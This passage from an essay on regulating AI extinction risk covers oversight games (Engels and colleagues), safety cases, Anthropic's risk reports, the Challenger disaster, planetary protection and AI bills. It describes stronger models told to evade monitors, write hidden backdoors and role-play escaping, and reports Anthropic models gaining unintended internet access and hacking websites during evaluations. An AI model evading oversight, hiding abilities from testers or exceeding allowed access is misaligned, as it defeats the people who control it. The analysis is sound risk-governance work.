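| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
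| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, so even the best of these results is little better than chance.

The calculation allows developers to use a chain of systems. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps had a 90% chance of success, the whole chain would have a 73% chance. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

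The high failure rates depend on several assumptions. The researchers told the stronger model to evade oversight, so it always tried. They chose a gap of 400 points, and a smaller gap would generally lower the failure rate. They also assumed that the trends continue for systems stronger than those they tested. In the code game, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so a 90% failure rate is an extrapolation.

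Some of the underlying results were more encouraging. In Mafia, greater general ability helped players detect deception more than it helped them deceive. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did better. In the code game, stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding the ones that worked.

Engels and colleagues think their method could estimate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of AI, once researchers have tried more realistic tests. (They give Compton's own figure as 3 × 10^-5, ten times higher than in Kent's account.) They don't present the results from these games as an estimate, so a failure rate of about 90% in Wargames doesn't mean a 90% chance of AI takeover. In the four-step example, it would replace only the 10^-2 chance that monitoring fails, raising the total from 10^-6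 to about 9 × 10^-5. The games don't measure how likely a real system is to try to escape or whether people could stop it afterwards, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

Their most useful contribution to setting a limit may be a formula for repeated risks. If each test of oversight has a probability p of permanent failure, and such tests come at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

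t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one test a year and a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 years. With a 10^-6 chance of failure each time, it takes about 690,000 years. Regulators could reduce the yearly risk by spacing out the dangerous steps as well as by making each one safer.

### Safety cases

A developer can combine test results and risk models in a structured argument called a safety case. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe during a year of deployment, then divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The smaller claims might be that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, that it shows no sign that it would try to escape, and that monitors would catch an attempt.

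A safety case can include a probability. Ziosi and colleagues cite several proposals under which developers would argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a deployment period is below an acceptable level. In practice, a few companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used safety cases, but only for particular risks.

Safety cases developed in industries with mature technology, where engineers understand the main ways a system can fail. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that they suit AI, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has identified, and a persuasive document might make a developer overconfident. The format still helps reviewers see exactly which claim they disagree with, but it cannot make the final probability more reliable than the evidence behind it.

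### What "low" means in a risk report

Anthropic publishes reports that resemble safety cases and summarises the risk in words. Its 2025 pilot report called the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting autonomously against people's intentions "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. The rating rose to "low" in an August report covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

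Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. It rates one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and, if it exists, catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report calculates the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But neither the overall rating nor the headings of the eight claims give a probability.

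In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one. He thinks several of the conclusions are probably right for current models but finds many of the arguments weak. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour, but he points out that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. He also notes that many of the other claims depend on the first, which is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly; the claims are therefore not independent safeguards.

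Outside reviewers can agree with a rating but find the developer's case for it unconvincing. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

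Without numbers, nobody can compare these ratings with a limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines such words numerically, uses "very unlikely" for anything from 0% to 10%. Suppose Anthropic meant the same, and that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" meant a 60% chance. The chance of unmitigated harm from that kind of misalignment could then be as high as 4%. If "very unlikely" meant one in a million, the chance would be 4 × 10^-7, or 100,000 times lower. Readers also can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" meant that the estimated risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. Publishing a range for each word would let outsiders check the multiplication and compare the result with a proposed limit, though it would not make the estimates more accurate.

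## Writing the limit into law and company rules

Anthropic can call a risk "low" because no regulator will block a release based on that word. If a law required a probability and blocked any system above a limit, the company's ability to sell its product would depend on the estimate, and its analysts would have a reason to keep the number low. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main objections to risk thresholds. The estimates are so uncertain that a company could get the number it wanted and still look rigorous.

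Analysts could greatly lower an estimate without lying. If the estimate is the product of ten uncertain numbers, halving each one makes it about a thousand times smaller, and each choice may still look reasonable on its own.

Even when analysts estimate risk honestly, some estimates will be too low, so models that exceed the limit can pass. Suppose 30 models each carry a true yearly risk of 10^-5 and the limit is 10^-6. Analysts are equally likely to get the risk right, overestimate it tenfold or underestimate it tenfold. About ten models would pass, each with ten times the risk the law allows. A developer that could commission three independent estimates and submit the lowest would pass about 70% of the time.

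Setting a limit in advance removes the temptation to see the estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. Brookhaven's reviewers could be accused of this when they called a risk of one in 10,000 comfortable. But a limit creates pressure to produce an estimate that falls below it.

### The space shuttle *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

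The record of earlier rockets did not support the managers, since about 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to one. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to one or that it ought to be. A regulator with a compliance target should worry about this confusion, because a developer can treat the number it needs as a finding.

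Estimates for the shuttle's main engines also varied with who gave them:

- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- Engineers at the manufacturer: 1 in 10,000
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall center: 1 in 300
- An independent consultant: 1 or 2 in 100

Feynman also found that the standards for certifying a flight had gradually loosened. The designers never intended the rubber seals in the booster rockets to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights. Managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence that some erosion was acceptable, and then a failed seal destroyed *Challenger*.

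NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The first loss, *Challenger*, came on the 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of at least one loss by then, while the managers' estimate implied a chance of 1 in 4,000.

Who estimates the risk matters at least as much as where the limit is set. Pressure to keep flying was apparently enough to make NASA's managers give a low estimate of the shuttle's risk, even though no law required them to meet a limit. If Congress had forbidden any launch with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and let management supply the estimate, the shuttle would have passed with a hundredfold margin, even though the engineers' estimate would have grounded it.

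### Limits on contaminating other worlds

Space agencies spent decades trying to comply with a numerical limit on the chance of carrying microbes from Earth to planets and moons that might have life. Contamination could ruin the search for that life, and nobody could undo it. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period of its exploration. Later guidelines for Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, allowed each mission a chance of 1 in 10,000.

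To show that a mission met the limit, engineers multiplied a chain of factors. The numbers here are invented:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Microbes on the spacecraft at launch | 100,000 |
| Share that survive the flight | 10^-1 |
| Chance that the spacecraft hits the moon | 10^-2 |
| Chance that a surviving microbe then reaches liquid water | 10^-3 |
| Chance that it grows there | 10^-4 |

The product is 10^-5, a tenth of the limit. Engineers can count microbes by swabbing the spacecraft and can calculate its path. But nobody has tested whether Earth microbes can grow in Europa's ocean, so the last factor is a guess. If the guess were 10^-2, the product for the same mission would be ten times the limit.

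In *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012), the US National Research Council advised agencies not to multiply such factors unless data clearly established each one's value, variation and independence from the others. It proposed a sequence of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the moon has liquid water and whether it has a source of chemical energy that microbes could use. A clear "no" to either would end the inquiry. If none of the answers cleared the mission, the spacecraft would need the strictest sterilisation.

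The council kept one probability threshold, under which a mission could also pass the test if its spacecraft had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a habitable region within 1,000 years. That chance depends on orbits and ice, on which scientists have data. NASA also continued to use the longer calculation, applying a probabilistic model to Europa Clipper, which it launched in 2024.

AI risk models have the same weakness, because the chance that governments fail to stop an escaped system is as much a guess as the chance that a microbe grows on Europa. The council's remedy, which relies on questions such as "Does this moon have liquid water?", works less well for AI because testing can affect the result, since a capable system may hide an ability from its testers.

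### What the rules say now

None of the main laws, codes and bills on advanced AI states a tolerable probability of extinction, or of any other catastrophe.

| Rule | What it counts | How it treats likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Severe risks" that each company defines | Companies may use risk estimates but need not |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Tiers of risk, defined mainly by capabilities | Companies may add risk estimates |
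| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No release with an "unreasonable risk" |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The same casualties and damage as SB 53 | Benefits must outweigh risks |
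| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September 2026 | Superintelligence and traits that "could lead to" it | Any possibility is enough |

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds.

The EU's code has more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which says measures against systemic risk should take account of severity and probability. Measure 4.1 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to describe how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A company could therefore write a limit on the probability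 of extinction into its framework, but it can comply without estimating any probability.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act went further by forbidding some releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

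The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives, comes closest to the economists' cost-benefit limits. It defines a developer's safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Applying this literally to extinction would require a value for human life and a decision about whether to count future generations, and the definition includes neither. Counting future people can lower the break-even risk about a millionfold, so two auditors could apply the definition to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

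### What companies say they will tolerate

Company frameworks are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company defined its tolerance by both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

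A few companies set partial limits, but they said least about the dangers closest to an AI takeover. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not state what chance of such a harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for attacks using weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure, but it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

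The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a poor document could score badly. Most of the scorers were at SaferAI, whose researchers helped develop the standard they applied. But anyone can read the frameworks and confirm that they give no probability. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and now issues regular risk reports, which still describe the danger in words.

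The law may encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Prosecutors would have much more to test if a company committed to "1 in a million" than if it committed to "acceptable" risk. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry's standards fall together.

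### Substitutes for an extinction limit

Legislators could regulate something easier to observe than the chance of extinction. Each alternative has its own weakness.

| Rule | What a regulator can observe | How a developer could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction limit | Only the evidence behind the estimate | Shade the inputs or pick friendly assessors | Takeover that people survive, unless the limit includes it |
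| Casualty threshold | Deaths and damage, afterwards | Call a small chance immaterial | The difference between 60 deaths and eight billion |
| Capability threshold | Test scores | Test weakly or define the threshold loosely | Dangers that no test covers |
| Banned behaviours | Incidents and test results | Monitor less, so as to find less | Disasters that involve none of the listed behaviours |
| Outright ban | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Work in secret, move abroad or dispute the definition | Dangers from AI that stays legal, and lost benefits |

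To apply a casualty threshold before a release, a regulator needs a forecast, just as it does for an extinction limit. A court would have to decide how likely the deaths must be for the risk to count as "foreseeable and material". A developer might argue that a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction is too small to be material, although it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. The threshold works better for reporting accidents and assigning blame after people have died.

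Capability thresholds can be precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is reached when a full generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. But most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. The value of even a precise threshold depends on the reasoning that connects it to a disaster, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had adequately shown that its thresholds and safeguards together kept the risk within a stated tolerance.

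A ban on specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself to outside computers, can be enforced without estimating the probability of extinction. Russell proposed rules of this kind to the Senate. An inspector can investigate one incident and establish what happened. But the penalty comes after the behaviour occurs, and the first serious breach could be the one that causes extinction.

### The proposed superintelligence ban

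A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI systems that have certain capacities, even if the systems have never used them. It lists six "precursor" traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before deployment.

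Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing systems already have these traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but its reading seems right. Like the company policies that Koessler and colleagues criticised, the bill ignores likelihood. It would ban a system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, even if the system would almost certainly never do so.

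Applying the ban on superintelligence also requires judgement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A system that equalled people at most tasks could fall under the first description but not the second. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test that capability directly, so officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence, much as they would a probability. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, so courts would probably demand a clearer definition.

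A ban is easier to check than a probability limit such as 10^-6, because large training runs need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can find. But a ban also gives up whatever the banned systems would have achieved. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the proposal a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. In that statement, ITIF did not weigh those gains against a chance of extinction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he also spoke of medical breakthroughs. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

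### Taking the estimate away from the developer

*Challenger* suggests that legislators who want an extinction limit should first decide who produces the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' figures or require outside assessors, and think regulators may have to make their own estimates. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the job to a federal programme. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme would carry out evaluations and risk assessments, and the responsible secretary would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days of the law taking effect.

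The Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed private auditor to judge whether their frameworks achieve acceptable risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The government could withdraw the licence of an auditor that was not independent. But developers would choose their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness might get little work. Auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited.

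There is good evidence that this arrangement matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

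An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund, financed by a levy on developers, but not the repeat measurements, because nobody can measure a probability of extinction. A second team could only make another estimate, which would expose careless work but not a mistake that both teams shared.

### Fixing the method

A regulator could also prescribe how assessors estimate the probability, including the definition of extinction, the period, the choice of experts and the rule for combining their answers. Developers could then no longer choose whichever method suited them. The regulator would also have to prescribe the wording of the questions, because it can change people's answers enormously.

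Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among people who each see only one part. For a biological attack, one assessor could judge how much an AI system helps with the idea, another how much it helps to acquire the material, and others the later steps up to release. An assessor who doesn't know the other figures cannot easily steer the total towards the limit. But assessors working separately could miss ways the parts depend on each other, such as a single failure that would defeat several safeguards at once, so someone has to check the whole chain for them.

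A prescribed method for calculating risk can support a binding limit, as it does for rocket launches. US regulators license launches under a limit on expected public casualties. Koessler and colleagues recount that regulators used to set the limit at 3 × 10^-5 for each of three hazards (flying debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three combined. Engineers can calculate where debris will fall and how many people live there, and they can compare their models with failed launches. An AI regulator could also prescribe a method, but it would have no failures of the relevant kind to compare it with, so the method could give every developer the same wrong answer.

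### Judging by the pessimistic end

An assessor can report a range instead of one number, and the law can require the top of that range to fall below the limit. Suppose a panel's central estimate of a model's risk is 10^-6 a year, and the top of its range is 10^-4, which it gives the risk only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the limit is 10^-5, the model passes on the central estimate, which is ten times lower than the limit, but fails on the top of the range, which is ten times higher.

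The pessimistic rule gives a developer a reason to pay for research that narrows the range, whereas a developer judged on the central estimate can profit from leaving the risk uncertain. The rule will also block some safe systems. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a choice about how many false alarms to accept for each missed danger, and for extinction there is a strong case for accepting many. The rule's weakness is that assessors can also narrow the range by being overconfident. The Lewis reviewers thought the margins of error in WASH-1400 were too narrow, even though no licence depended on them.

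### Intermediate targets

The regulator could enforce measurable targets derived from the extinction limit rather than the limit itself, as the NRC did with core damage. If it wanted a yearly risk below 10^-6 and assumed that 1 in 10,000 escape attempts missed by monitoring would end in extinction, it could allow at most 0.01 missed attempts a year. If testing suggested that a system would make one attempt a year, monitors could miss no more than 1% of attempts. About 300 realistic trials without a miss would support that figure, provided that the system behaved in trials as it does in use.

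Companies have not adopted even targets like this. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies set numerical standards for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate of 1% for attempts to get around a model's restrictions. No company scored above 10% on this criterion.

The one-in-10,000 assumption is still a guess. If the true figure is one in ten, a developer could meet the 1% target exactly and still run a yearly extinction risk of 10^-3. But the guess would be public and the same for every developer, and the regulator would have made it before any company had a product ready to release. Developers would then compete to meet a target that testers can check.

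### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this poor, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. If nobody can tell whether a system is above the limit, it can be released under a rule that makes the regulator prove that it is above before intervening, but not under one that makes the developer prove that it is below. Russell and Häggström both want the developer to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies must.

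Drug companies can meet the burden of proof because they can run trials. No AI developer could now prove that its yearly extinction risk is below 10^-8, for the reasons that apply to all such small probabilities, and probably none could prove that it is below one in a million either. A strict limit with the burden on developers would therefore work as a ban on advanced AI until the science of risk estimation improved. Some supporters of the limit would welcome a ban, and they should say so, because legislators who think they are adopting a safety standard ought to know that no company can currently meet it.

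### Whether the limit should bind

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates are unreliable. For example, an estimate above the threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger further testing, perhaps by outsiders. A company might keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or the capability was very valuable. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to guide decisions more directly as risk estimation improves.

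A binding limit would take the decision away from people under pressure to proceed. A company with a valuable product can usually find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. *Challenger*'s managers launched despite engineers' warnings. Casar says of voluntary commitments that no other industry relies on companies' own tolerance for risk. A fixed limit would also let developers choose the cheapest way of meeting it, and it would not go out of date when the technology changed.

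However, a binding limit also obliges the regulator to accept an estimate that falls below it. A developer with an estimate of 10^-7 would have a legal claim to proceed, and a regulator with well-founded doubts might have to prove them in court. Under a similar rule, the NASA managers who put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 would have been entitled to launch.

A law could avoid this by using the limit only to block releases. An independent estimate above the limit would stop a release, but a developer with an estimate below it would still have to pass the capability tests, meet the intermediate targets and satisfy the regulator's own reviewers. This fits the evidence, since it takes far less certainty to show that a risk is too high than to show that it is low enough. People would still argue over whose estimate counts. One pessimistic assessor could stop a safe system,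 so the law would need a rule about how many assessors must agree, and that rule might matter more than the limit itself.
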